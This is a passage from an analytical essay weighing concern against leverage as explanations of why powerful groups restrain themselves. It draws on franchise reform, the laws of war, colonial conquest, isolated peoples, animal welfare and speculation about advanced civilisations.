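In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) used the Swing riots to test whether fear of revolution changed votes. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread across southern England as farm labourers protested against poor conditions. Most of them happened between the 1830 election and the 1831 election, which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies.

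Each additional riot nearby increased the reformers' share of seats by about 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions. Their overall share rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. By this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck call this about half the increase, although it is closer to two-fifths. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no detectable effect, and the number of riots did not predict the 1830 result, which came before most of them.

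Riots might still have been more common in places that were already turning toward reform. The riots spread along roads from the village of Sevenoaks, so Aidt and Franck also used each constituency's distance from there to predict its number of riots. This method and others gave effects two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole increase. The larger estimates depend on distance from Sevenoaks being connected with the rise in support for reform only through the riots. Aidt and Franck adjusted for types of farming and links to London but could not rule out every regional difference.

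The treatment of the labourers suggests that the results reflect the elite's fear of them rather than any sympathy voters might have felt on seeing hungry people riot. The government hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The Reform Act of 1832 gave votes mainly to middle-class property owners and none to the labourers. In 1834, the reformed Parliament made relief for the poor much harsher.

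*Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) covers a wider area, European countries from 1820 to 1938. It uses revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat at home, because a domestic reform is unlikely to have caused a revolution abroad. Reform was more likely after such a revolution. *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, a summary for general readers by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, gives the increase in the odds as 75%. For example, a country with a 5% chance of reform in a quiet year would have a chance of about 8.4% after a revolution nearby.

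Revolutions can also spread democratic ideals, and neighbouring countries often suffer the same wars and bad harvests, so the estimate cannot fully isolate the effect of fear. But fear fits the timing better than the idea that elites gradually came to believe in equality. As Acemoglu and Robinson point out, educated people across Europe could read Enlightenment philosophers by the early nineteenth century, yet German and Swedish elites extended the vote much later than British elites did.

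These studies also give some evidence on whether restraint grows with maturity. An earlier version of *Workers of the world, unite!* found little support for modernization theory, in which economic development brings democracy. Aidt and Franck's *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, a study of Parliament's 1831 vote on reform, found only limited support. Development may still have mattered indirectly, by bringing workers together in cities where they could organise.

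### Rival parties and the votes of women

Elites were sometimes divided. In 1867, the Conservative politician Benjamin Disraeli passed a larger extension of the vote than the one he had helped defeat a year earlier. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb and others have explained such reforms as attempts to win the support of new voters.

Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this, because the reform increased the number of voters by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where Conservatives were strongest. The party lost the next election. They think both parties saw reform as inevitable after large protests in 1866 and competed over its details. This is plausible, but the Conservatives could still have been seeking votes even though they lost. Disraeli may also have wanted to split his opponents and stay in office for another year.

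Changed beliefs better explain why women got the vote. Britain gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918 and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. Campaigners had smashed windows and bombed buildings before the First World War, but they did not threaten a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that a change in social values was probably the main cause. They add that giving women the vote did not greatly change how much the rich would have to pay the poor. This means that G in the inequality was small for the rich, so even a modest change in beliefs could have been enough.

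### Bargaining with soldiers

Rulers may also give people rights because they need them as soldiers. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in 1954 that societies tend to be more equal when a larger share of the population serves in war. A ruler who relies on a small force of armoured horsemen can ignore most of his subjects, but one who needs a million riflemen has to keep them willing to fight. Swedish suffrage campaigners linked military service to the vote in the slogan "one man, one gun, one vote".

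Some evidence supports it. Aidt and Jensen found signs that war led to wider voting rights. Britain dropped its remaining property requirements for male voters in 1918, after millions of men had served in the First World War. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage argue in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that countries with mass armies in the world wars raised taxes on the wealthy much more than countries without them, because voters thought it unfair for some people to risk their lives while others made money.

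However, soldiers do not automatically gain political power. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814, but until 1918 it used a voting system that gave the rich far more influence than the poor. Rulers can force men to serve and can use trained soldiers to suppress protests.

Promises to soldiers have the same weakness as promises to the poor. More than a million Indians served overseas in the First World War. In 1917, while the war was still undecided, Britain promised India gradual progress toward self-government. In 1919, after victory, it extended its wartime powers to imprison people without trial, and its troops killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar. Britain also introduced limited elected government in the provinces that year, but it kept control of the army, the police and most taxes.

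If rulers give rights in return for military service, they have less reason to do so when armies need fewer people. Better technology could reduce ordinary people's leverage in this way. Citizens who already vote may be able to keep their rights, but people without the vote would have less to offer in return for rights.

### Prisoners, civilians and poison gas

Enemies can also protect each other's soldiers. In 1859, the Swiss businessman Henry Dunant saw thousands of wounded men lying untreated after the battle of Solferino in northern Italy. He wrote a book about it and helped found the Red Cross. In 1864, twelve states signed the first Geneva Convention, which required armies to care for the wounded on both sides.

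Dunant acted out of concern, but governments also had a selfish reason to sign. A wounded man is no longer dangerous, so sparing him gives up little military advantage, and each side wants the same protection for those of its own wounded whom the enemy captures. Later treaties extended similar protection to prisoners and banned weapons such as poison gas.

The political scientist James Morrow tested what makes states obey these rules in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He compared the conduct of opposing sides in twentieth-century wars on issues such as prisoners, bombing, chemical weapons and civilians. A state usually obeyed the rules more closely when its opponent did, especially when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies also behaved better if they had ratified it, which suggests that they felt some obligation or feared criticism at home.

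Reciprocity works best when commanders can control what their side does. Only a government can launch a large gas attack, so the enemy knows whom to blame. But a frightened soldier can shoot a civilian without orders, and the other side cannot easily tell whether the killing was policy. Morrow found that compliance with the laws of war was especially poor in the treatment of civilians.

In *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied only the killing of civilians, in every war between states from 1900 to 2003. They found no evidence that countries that had signed the treaties killed fewer civilians on purpose. This was true even of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had signed. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, and wars to conquer territory. In these situations, G in the inequality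 is high because killing civilians may help to win the war or clear the land.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Morrow measured how well each side obeyed many different rules, while Valentino and colleagues measured civilian deaths, which are covered by the rules that states break most easily. Neither study can fully show that reciprocity causes restraint. Two armies may both become brutal because the war is desperate, without either copying the other. States that already intend to behave well may also be the most willing to sign treaties.

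Germany and Britain both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other's troops or cities. Fear of retaliation is an obvious explanation. Italy had promised not to use gas, but it dropped mustard gas on Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas many times in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. If disgust at gas had been the main restraint, Italy and Japan should have held back too.

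Germany's treatment of prisoners varied just as sharply by nationality. About 4% of British and American prisoners died in German captivity, compared with more than half of the 5.7 million Soviet prisoners. Germany's leaders did not care about Soviet prisoners because they regarded Slavs as inferior, and they worried little about retaliation because they expected a quick victory. The death rate fell in 1942 after Germany began to need the survivors' labour, an extreme case of Olson's argument about tribute.

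### Four years with a nuclear monopoly

The United States used two nuclear bombs against Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test its first until 29 August 1949. Fearon's theory seems to apply here, because the weaker rival was catching up. Some people wanted to act before it did. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous peace campaigner, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of nuclear weapons.

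But the United States was less powerful than its atomic monopoly suggests. The historian David Alan Rosenberg reported in 1982 that it had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble each one. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

In May 1949, a committee of officers led by General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the bombing might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could still have invaded western Europe. America had sent most of its soldiers home, so its allies were in effect hostages, and R was large even though no Soviet bomber could reach Washington and return.

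The American government also had less reason to start a terrible war right away because it expected several more years of advantage. In mid-1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first bomb in 1953.

Moral objections appear in the records too. NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union partly because it would be "morally corrosive". But it also argued that nuclear attacks would probably not force a surrender. President Truman said publicly that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. Later that year, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson after he told a journalist that he could destroy Soviet nuclear sites in a week.

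These objections were more about who started the war than how many people died in it. The same government had bombed Japanese cities and planned to destroy Soviet ones if war came. This looks more like a norm against unprovoked attack than benevolence, because restraint depended much less on the harm to civilians than on whether an attack was provoked.

The monopoly is therefore weak evidence that a state with overwhelming power will spare its rival. For most of the period, the United States could not have got what it wanted by force without consequences its leaders would have found unacceptable. The early 1950s are in some ways a better test. By 1953, the United States had more than 1,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had far fewer. President Eisenhower's government discussed preventive war and rejected it in 1954. But by then the Soviet Union could have dropped nuclear bombs on America's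 allies, so fear may again have been enough to prevent an attack.

### Telling concern from leverage

Concern often started these changes, but it rarely carried them through without help.

| Case | Part played by concern or norms | Part played by leverage | What would distinguish them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolition | Started the campaign and kept its core supporters loyal | British voters, and revolts by the enslaved | Whether Britain persisted when more voters wanted cheap sugar |
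| The vote | Probably the main cause of votes for women | Fear of revolution and the need for soldiers | Whether rights survived after the threat passed |
| Laws of war | Inspired the first treaties | Fear that the enemy would do the same | How armies treated enemies who could not retaliate |
| Nuclear monopoly | Made starting a war harder to justify | Soviet armies near America's allies | What leaders chose when they expected an easy victory |

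Concern for slaves was strong enough to keep sugar expensive in Britain for years, but it was defeated once many voters organised for free trade. In 1841, the government proposed lower duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Abolitionists helped to defeat the plan, and the government fell. Britons continued to pay more than £5 million a year extra for sugar grown by free workers. But in 1846, after a mass campaign for free trade, Parliament voted to equalise the duties. Sugar production in Cuba and Brazil grew quickly, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 people a year.

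Even so, Parliament did not bring slavery back to its own colonies, and in 1850 it refused to withdraw the navy's African patrols. People had come to see opposition to slavery as part of what Britain stood for. This looks like a norm, and a norm can outlast the feeling and the bargain that produced it.

In the American South, black men lost federal protection and then lost the vote. After the Civil War, the federal government gave black men the vote and sent troops to enforce it. Hundreds of thousands voted, and some won seats in Congress. The last troops stopped protecting southern state governments in 1877. Over the next three decades, white southerners used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote away from nearly all black men in the region. The Constitution still guaranteed their right to vote, but the federal government, the only outside power strong enough to enforce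 it, had stopped trying.

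## Conquered peoples, isolated tribes and animals

Black southerners kept some leverage after they lost the vote, because landowners still needed their labour. Other peoples have had almost nothing to offer the much stronger peoples they faced, and little means of resisting them. Nearly all animals are in the same position with humans. When V, R and S in the inequality are close to zero, only concern, a norm or a small G can protect the weaker side.

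### The Moriori

The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 km east of New Zealand, and had outlawed war and killing under Nunuku's law. In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a British ship. According to the historical summary in New Zealand's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021*, they had heard that the islands were attractive and believed that the Moriori would offer little resistance.

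The Moriori welcomed and fed the newcomers. When the newcomers began to walk the land, the Moriori held a council. They outnumbered the newcomers by about two to one, but the newcomers had muskets. Some Moriori wanted to fight, but the elders Torea and Tapata persuaded them to keep Nunuku's law. After the Moriori returned to their villages, the newcomers attacked them, killed about 300 people by Māori accounts, and enslaved the rest.

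In 1862, Moriori elders wrote down the names of people who had been alive in 1835, leaving out many children whose names they could not recall. The *1862 Moriori Petition* (2018) summarises their list of 1,663 people. The invaders killed 226 of them directly in the attack, about one in seven. Another 1,336, or four in five, died later from abuse or from what the Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair, and 101 survived. European diseases also killed Moriori in these years, and the list does not separate those deaths from the ones caused by ill-treatment.

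The later deaths do not fit Olson's account of the stationary bandit. An owner who expected to live off his slaves for decades would want them to survive and have children. But according to the NZ Herald, the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori and Moriori claims against the Crown, reported that the owners forbade Moriori to marry or have children. The owners may have valued the land much more than a future supply of workers. When the two tribes fought over the best harbour a few years later, they seem to have held back. Many had relatives on the other side, and both sides had guns, so either concern or fear could explain their restraint.

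Britain, as a third party, could have helped. It annexed the islands in 1842 and knew about the slavery, but its officials did nothing to relieve it before the late 1850s. A new magistrate announced the end of slavery in 1863. In 1870, a court awarded more than 97% of the land to Māori, largely because they had conquered it. Many of the surviving Moriori then left, and by 1901 only 31 remained on the islands, down from at least 2,000 before contact with Europeans.

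Descendants of the conquerors dispute parts of this history. The best-known account, Michael King's *Moriori: A People Rediscovered* (1989), portrays the invaders as men for whom fighting had become a habit. McClurg (2017), in *Special Factors (3) Relevant to Ngāti Mutunga o Wharekauri Settlement Redress*, replies on behalf of Ngāti Mutunga that they were refugees. He argues that stronger tribes had driven them from their homeland, and that every alternative to leaving carried a high risk of death or slavery. At one fort there, an enemy killed or captured more than 1,000 people. He also cites the historian Tony Walzl, who found that King had shortened a magistrate's letter about the beating of slaves. In the full letter, the magistrate calls such beatings exceptional and adds that the "better disposed" Māori condemned them.

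The New Zealand parliamentary committee that reported on the *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill* considered Ngāti Mutunga's objections to the official history but kept the text, which it considered an accurate summary of facts agreed between Moriori and the Crown. Ngāti Mutunga were not a party to that agreement. Even if McClurg is right about why they came, this mainly raises our estimate of G, since a safe home is worth a great deal to refugees. Their need for refuge does not explain why they enslaved people who had met to discuss sharing the islands with them.

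### Tasmania

McClurg also quotes the ethnologist H. D. Skinner, who wrote in 1923 that Europeans were in no position to condemn the Māori after what they had done to the Tasmanians. The British began settling Tasmania in 1803. Violence was sporadic while there were few settlers, but their numbers grew from about 2,000 in 1815 to 24,000 in 1830. By then they had 680,000 sheep, many on grassland where Aboriginal people hunted.

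Aboriginal Tasmanians had only a few hundred fighters, armed with spears, but they killed about 200 colonists. The colonists stayed. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in 1828, and in 1830 he sent 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long line to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people. They killed two and captured two. Arthur had more success with George Augustus Robinson, who travelled with Aboriginal negotiators and persuaded most of the survivors to surrender. The government then exiled them to Flinders Island, where their number fell from about 220 in 1833 to 46 in 1847.

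Historians disagree about how many people the colonists killed. Lyndall Ryan estimates 878 from 1823 to 1834. Nicholas Clements estimates that frontier violence in the east killed about 600, with a range of 400 to 1,000. Keith Windschuttle argued in 2002 that colonists killed only about 120 people and that disease did far more damage. Ryan's *'The long shadow of remembrance'* traces the argument over massacres back to 1835, although the conflict is one of the best documented of Australia's frontier wars.

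The size of the original population is even less certain. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart collected estimates from 800 to 20,000 in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* (2024), and think the higher ones are more likely. Taylor gives a figure of about 6,000 in *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803-1876*, with just over 100 left in exile by 1835. If 6,000 is right, even Ryan's figure for killings is only 15% of the population, so most of the decline had other causes.

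Disease was probably the largest of these, but it is hard to separate from conquest. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart find no evidence that smallpox reached Tasmania. They point instead to lung disease and to venereal disease, which reduced births. Settlers spread venereal disease partly by abducting women. People who lose their hunting grounds also become malnourished, which weakens their immune systems. The colonists did not intend most of these deaths, but they could have prevented many by leaving Aboriginal people their land.

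British officials were concerned about Aboriginal people, but not enough to stop settlers from taking land they badly wanted. London told the first lieutenant governor to punish violence against Aboriginal people, and Arthur threatened to prosecute anyone who murdered them. In 1830, the minister responsible for the colonies warned that their extinction would permanently disgrace Britain. Meanwhile, hundreds of thousands of Britons were signing petitions to free slaves in the Caribbean. But in Tasmania, the authorities prosecuted only one colonist for killing an Aboriginal person, and they kept granting land.

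### Allies around the Great Lakes

Native peoples around the Great Lakes of North America did better for a long time. *The Middle Ground* (1991), by the historian Richard White, describes their dealings with Europeans from 1650 to 1815. The French wanted furs, which Native hunters supplied, and warriors to help them against the British. In return, French governors gave presents every year and mediated quarrels. They often accepted Native customs even in cases of murder, which a killer's people could settle with gifts to the victim's family.

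After Britain defeated France in Canada in 1760, General Jeffery Amherst saw no further need for the presents to Native peoples and cut them. In 1763, an alliance of Native peoples captured eight British forts. The British brought back the presents and tried to stop colonists from settling west of the Appalachian mountains. Later they wanted Native allies against the United States, and many Native people fought on the British side in the War of 1812. But Britain made peace in 1814 without winning them a territory of their own, and afterwards it had little need for them as soldiers.

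American settlers no longer had to fear a British alliance, and they wanted farmland. Ohio had about 45,000 non-Native inhabitants in 1800 and 1.5 million in 1840. The last organised Native people in the state, the Wyandot, left in 1843 under federal pressure.

The timing suggests that leverage had protected them, but G rose as their leverage fell, because fur traders could do business without taking much land and farmers could not. The French were also not especially gentle. When the Meskwaki, or Fox, obstructed French trade and fought France's allies, the French and those allies tried to destroy them, and killed hundreds of men, women and children in 1730.

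### Leaving isolated peoples alone

Trade and military alliances cannot explain why some governments now protect peoples who avoid all contact. Brazil's Indigenous agency, Funai, used to attract isolated groups with metal tools and other gifts so that they would settle and make way for roads and farms. Many died of common diseases soon afterwards. Officials contacted the Panará in 1973, and by 1975 only 79 of several hundred were alive. In 1987, after field agents led by Sydney Possuelo pressed for a change, Funai adopted a policy of leaving isolated peoples alone unless their survival was at risk.

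Funai protected 8,070 hectares of forest for one man for more than twenty years, although cattle ranches surrounded it and ranchers wanted the land. He was the last survivor of a people in the state of Rondônia, where gunmen working for ranchers had probably killed the others. He refused all contact and died in 2022. He had no goods to offer in return for the protection, and no allies or children who might do so later.

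India protects the Sentinelese, who live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal and may number between 50 and 200. From 1967 until the mid-1990s, Indian officials occasionally visited with coconuts and other gifts. The government then stopped the visits, and it bans outsiders from coming within about 5 km of the island. The Sentinelese killed two fishermen in 2006. Latin America Bureau's *Survival International report* mentions that they also killed an American missionary in 2018. India's navy could have taken the island in a day, but the government did not punish the islanders and left the missionary's body on the island.

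Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) is the most recent attempt to count uncontacted groups. The organisation, which campaigns for Indigenous rights, found at least 196 in ten countries, according to PBS News' *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025). This is near the top of the range of 100 to 200 that EBSCO's *Uncontacted peoples* (2025) attributes to experts. Nobody knows how many people belong to these groups. Newser's *'Silent Genocides' Could Wipe Out 100 Groups in 10 Years* reports that Survival International counted 124 of the groups in Brazil. Funai lists 114 possible groups but has confirmed only 28, because confirming a group takes years of searching for traces without meeting anyone.

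According to the same survey, logging threatens nearly 65% of the groups, mining about 40% and agribusiness around 20%. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) gives a combined figure of 90% for logging, mining, oil and gas. Survival International wants governments to act, so it has a reason to count threats broadly. But even if the true share is much lower, outsiders want much of this land or its resources, and official protection often goes largely unenforced.

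### Whether these policies need benevolence

A government might leave isolated peoples alone because their land is worth little. This is a strong explanation, because groups that lived on good farmland or near navigable rivers mostly lost their isolation long ago, and those that remain tend to live where few outsiders wanted to go. North Sentinel covers only about 60 square kilometres and has no harbour. The forest that Funai guarded in Rondônia was more valuable. If a hectare was worth $2,000, the whole area was worth about $16 million, a fortune for a rancher but only 8 cents per Brazilian.

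Officials usually justify these policies by citing the risk of disease. Disease increases H, because a visitor with influenza could kill half of a small isolated group. But a government that gave these people's lives no weight would have no reason to avoid infecting them, and an epidemic would even clear the land. So the argument from disease supports benevolence as the explanation, unless the government fears only blame for the deaths.

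Brazil had reason to fear foreign blame in the 1980s. It was deeply in debt, and in 1985 the World Bank had suspended payments for a road and settlement scheme in the Amazon after protests about the scheme's effects on forests and Indigenous peoples. Foreign opinion can explain part of Brazil's policy through S. But the foreigners who protested had nothing to gain from isolated tribes. As with British voters and Caribbean slaves, a powerful third party protected people partly because some of its members cared about them. Foreign pressure explains less of India's policy, since few foreigners knew of the Sentinelese before 2018.

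India also offers a case where G is higher. Great Nicobar, an island several hundred kilometres south of North Sentinel, lies close to one of the world's busiest shipping routes. A few hundred Shompen live in its forest, and many of them avoid outsiders. In 2022, the Indian government approved a port, an airport, a power plant and a new town there, at an expected cost of about $9 billion. The government says the project will not displace the Shompen. In 2024, 39 scholars of genocide warned that it would be a death sentence for them, mainly because thousands of newcomers would bring disease. The risk of disease is the justification for leaving the Sentinelese alone, but it did not stop the government from approving this project, which has a much larger expected gain.

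### Useful animals and protected ones

Animals provide far more evidence than isolated tribes. Figures from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations show how many land animals people kill for food:

| | 1961 | Early 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.1 billion | 8 billion |
| Land animals slaughtered in a year | About 8 billion | More than 80 billion |
| Animals slaughtered per person | 2.6 | About 10 |

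More than nine in ten of these animals are chickens. The researchers Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate that people also catch between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish a year.

Farmers gain a lot by keeping their animals alive for a time, so V is high, and they feed cattle, treat their diseases and protect them from wolves, as Olson's rancher does. This has made some species extremely numerous without making their lives good. A chicken bred for meat usually lives about six weeks, often in a shed with tens of thousands of others, because killing it at that age is most profitable. Animals can also stop being useful. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, as tractors, cars and trucks replaced them.

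Even a hunter who plans far ahead may not spare a wild species. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a whaling company could make the most money by killing every whale if the whales bred slowly enough. Suppose a whale population is worth 100 and grows by 4% a year. The company can catch whales worth 4 every year forever, starting next year, or catch them all now for 100. With a discount factor δ, the yearly catches are worth 4δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 100 only if δ is above about 0.96. If the company can earn 7% a year by investing the 100 elsewhere, it has no financial reason to spare the whales.

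Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in the 1985–86 season, and some populations have since recovered well. Campaigners had persuaded many people that whales were intelligent and that killing them was cruel. But by 1982, industry had replaced whale oil with vegetable and mineral oils, whalers had already killed most of the large whales, and most countries that voted for the moratorium had no whaling industry left. Norway, Iceland and Japan still had whaling industries, and all three later resumed commercial whaling. Concern for whales was real, but the moratorium passed when G was small for most of those who voted.

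Endangered species have received stronger protection. In 1978, the US Supreme Court stopped the completion of the Tellico Dam in Tennessee because it threatened the snail darter, a small fish, and the Endangered Species Act of 1973 made no exception for expense. Congress then set up a committee that could grant exceptions. The committee refused to exempt the dam, partly because it was not worth finishing even though it was almost complete. In 1979, Congress exempted the dam anyway. The fish survived because biologists had moved some to other rivers, and they later found more elsewhere.

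### More concern and more harm

People in rich societies express more concern for animals than their ancestors did, and this concern has changed the law. Britain banned cruelty to cattle in 1822. The European Union's main treaty has recognised animals as sentient beings since 2009, and the Union's ban on the barest cages for hens took effect in 2012. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters voted for a law against selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces.

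Yet people also eat more meat as they become richer. Meat supply per person is well over 100 kg a year in the United States and less than 10 kg in many of the poorest countries. In China, it rose from about 4 kg in 1961 to more than 60 kg. The shift from beef to chicken increases the number of animals further, since one steer provides as much meat as 150 or more chickens. If kinder treatment reduced the average animal's suffering by 30% while the number of animals grew tenfold, total suffering would still be seven times as high.

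Higher income doesn't always have this effect. Indians eat very little meat for their income, largely because of religious norms. Germans ate noticeably less meat in 2022 than in 2018, and many gave animal welfare as a reason. But no country has yet become rich and then largely stopped raising animals for food.

The law also tends to be weakest where protection would be most expensive. The US Department of Agriculture does not apply the 1958 humane slaughter law to chickens, which make up the great majority of land animals killed in the country. The European ban on bare cages still allows "enriched" cages, which have a perch and a nest and give each hen 750 square centimetres, slightly more than a sheet of office paper. South Korea voted in 2024 to ban the dog-meat trade, after most Koreans had stopped eating dogs, but has no plan to ban pork.

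Shoppers' choices roughly show how much weight people give to animals. Suppose cage-free eggs cost 3 cents more each and a hen lays 300 a year. Keeping one hen out of a cage then costs shoppers $9 a year. If a shopper knows this and still buys the cheaper eggs, aH in the inequality is less than $9 for a year in a cage. In 2008, more than 63% of Californian voters supported an earlier measure against cages, although cage-free eggs made up less than a tenth of those sold.

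This gap does not prove the voters were insincere. Many shoppers do not know how hens live, and some doubt the labels. One person's purchase also has almost no effect on the use of cages, whereas a law makes everyone pay. People may therefore support a rule they would not follow alone, much as taxpayers support a tax without sending the government extra money. Still, many people who say they care about hens will not give up even a few dollars a year for one. The same people may spend thousands on treatment for a sick dog, so their concern depends more on which animal it is than on how much it can suffer.

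The treatment of conquered peoples, isolated tribes and animals likewise suggests that the powerful are sometimes benevolent toward those without leverage. Nothing else fully explains why Brazil guarded a forest for one man. But the powerful usually give up little when they are benevolent, and they often stop when they could gain a lot by taking what the weak have.

### Restraint that was not cheap

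British abolition is one exception to the last part of that conclusion, although slaves could revolt and the campaigners had votes. The best recent exception involving isolated people is from Ecuador, where 59% of voters chose in August 2023 to end oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, where the Tagaeri and Taromenane live in isolation. The state oil company expected this to cost the country about $1.2 billion a year, about 1% of national income or $67 per person. Most Ecuadorians are far from rich, and the isolated groups could offer them nothing.

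Many voters were also thinking of the forest, its wildlife and the climate, so only part of the sacrifice was for the isolated groups. In Orellana, the province that contains the oil field, most voters wanted drilling to continue. The government had a year to close the field, but by the end of it had closed only a handful of about 240 wells and said it needed about five more years. The government was short of money and kept taking a large gain that a majority had voted to give up.

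The protection of the northern spotted owl is harder to reconcile with the claim that benevolence gives way to economic interests. The owl lives in the old forests of the American Pacific Northwest, whose timber was worth billions of dollars. The US government listed it as threatened in 1990, and court orders and a new forest plan then cut logging on federal land there by more than three-quarters. The economists Ann Ferris and Eyal Frank estimated in 2021 that protecting the owl eliminated about 30,000 timber jobs in the region. Most of the protection has lasted over thirty years.

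Part of the explanation is that the people who demanded the protection were not the ones who lost their jobs. For most Americans, G was a slightly higher price for wood, and many valued the old forests in themselves or wanted to visit them. Congress also passed the law in 1973, long before anyone knew it would close sawmills in Oregon. A general rule can therefore commit a society to more restraint than it would choose in a particular case, as long as the courts enforce the rule and Congress does not make an exception.

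Protecting the spotted owl as a species is also different from caring about individual owls. Barred owls from eastern North America have spread into the same forests and are driving the spotted owls out. In 2024, the US government approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over thirty years. A barred owl can presumably suffer as much as a spotted owl, but the law gives only the spotted owl special protection, because it is rare.

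## Whether advanced civilisations would have to be restrained

Nobody has seen a civilisation live for thousands of years with weapons that could destroy it. Humans have had nuclear weapons for about eighty years, and the settlers in Tasmania and the invaders of the Chatham Islands could have lost their wars without endangering humanity. Two arguments support the idea that restraint might become necessary only at a higher level of power. The survival argument is that civilisations with very destructive technology last only if they have become restrained. The stronger-observer argument is that a civilisation should treat weaker ones well because a stronger one may later judge it.

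### Which civilisations last

In 1980, the physicist Frank Tipler argued that no advanced aliens exist, because they would have filled the Galaxy long ago with machines that copy themselves. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman replied in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). They argued that a society with weapons of mass destruction must soon control its aggression or destroy itself, so the societies that survive long enough to travel between the stars will know how to live peacefully with others.

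The argument has four steps:

1. As technology advances, the power to destroy grows faster than the power to defend.
2. Aggressive civilisations with this power soon destroy themselves.
3. The civilisations that last are those whose members have stopped attacking one another.
4. These civilisations also spare the weaker ones they meet.

Advanced civilisations could end up restrained even if none ever changed its ways, because the aggressive ones would die out. Suppose a galaxy starts with four kinds of civilisation. Those whose members fight each other have a 10% chance of destroying themselves each century, and the others have a 1% chance.

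| Kind of civilisation | Share at the start | Share of those left after 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals who fight each other | 70% | 2% |
| Rivals who are gentle toward everyone | 10% | 33% |
| Rivals who are gentle only toward each other | 10% | 33% |
| A single ruler without rivals | 10% | 33% |

Nearly all the quarrelsome civilisations have died out, as Sagan and Newman would expect. But among the survivors, those that are gentle toward everyone are no more common than those that are gentle only toward their equals. Robbing a powerless neighbour does not make a civilisation more likely to destroy itself, so selection through self-destruction cannot remove civilisations that rob the weak.

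Over a long time, selection may favour civilisations whose members are restrained by goodwill over those whose members are restrained only by fear. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Suppose such errors give a civilisation of fearful rivals a 2% risk of destruction each century, and a civilisation of friendly rivals a 1% risk. If the two kinds start out equally common, there will be about 160 friendly civilisations for every fearful one after 50,000 years. This is a good reason to expect very old civilisations to be at peace among themselves, but the argument applies only to members who can destroy each other.

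### Extinction, one ruler or compassion

The American technologist and philosopher Lincoln Cannon has made the survival argument part of a case for faith in God. He is a transhumanist, someone who hopes that technology will greatly extend people's abilities, and he thinks that beings with such abilities probably created our world. In an early version of his argument, included in *Compassion Argument*, a list of his articles on the subject, he assumes that the power to destroy has grown faster than the power to defend. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), Cannon wrote that the central question is whether humans can survive long enough to become vastly more powerful without also becoming more benevolent. He was undecided, but he doubted that a superintelligence too inflexible to become benevolent could last.

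In *New God Argument Version 4.0* (2026), Cannon sets out three possibilities, at least one of which he takes to be true:

- Humans will probably become extinct before they develop a superhuman civilisation.
- A superhuman civilisation will probably centralise power.
- Superhuman civilisations will probably be more compassionate than we are.

He then assumes that humans probably will not become extinct first and probably will decentralise power, which leaves only compassion. He claims that people who trust in a superhuman future with decentralised power should also trust in its compassion. He does not claim to have proved that superhuman civilisations would be compassionate.

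Wójtowicz (2025), in *Lincoln Cannon's Transhumanist Argument for Faith in God*, found an earlier version of Cannon's argument valid only if "probably" means a chance above 50%. He cites a survey in which people took the word to mean anything from 45% to 85%. Even with the stricter meaning, uncertainty compounds across steps. If a surviving civilisation has a 60% chance of decentralising power, and 80% of those that decentralise it become compassionate, then only 48% of surviving civilisations become compassionate in this way, too few to say that they probably will.

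Wójtowicz has a more serious objection to the argument's content. He accepts that destructive power will probably grow, but finds little support for the claim that greater compassion would follow. He also asks whom superhuman beings would be compassionate toward, since Cannon does not say whether he means one another, animals or artificial minds. Cannon mentions that violence has fallen as governments have grown stronger, but the evidence for this is weakest where the victims have no leverage.

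### Whether weapons stay ahead of defences

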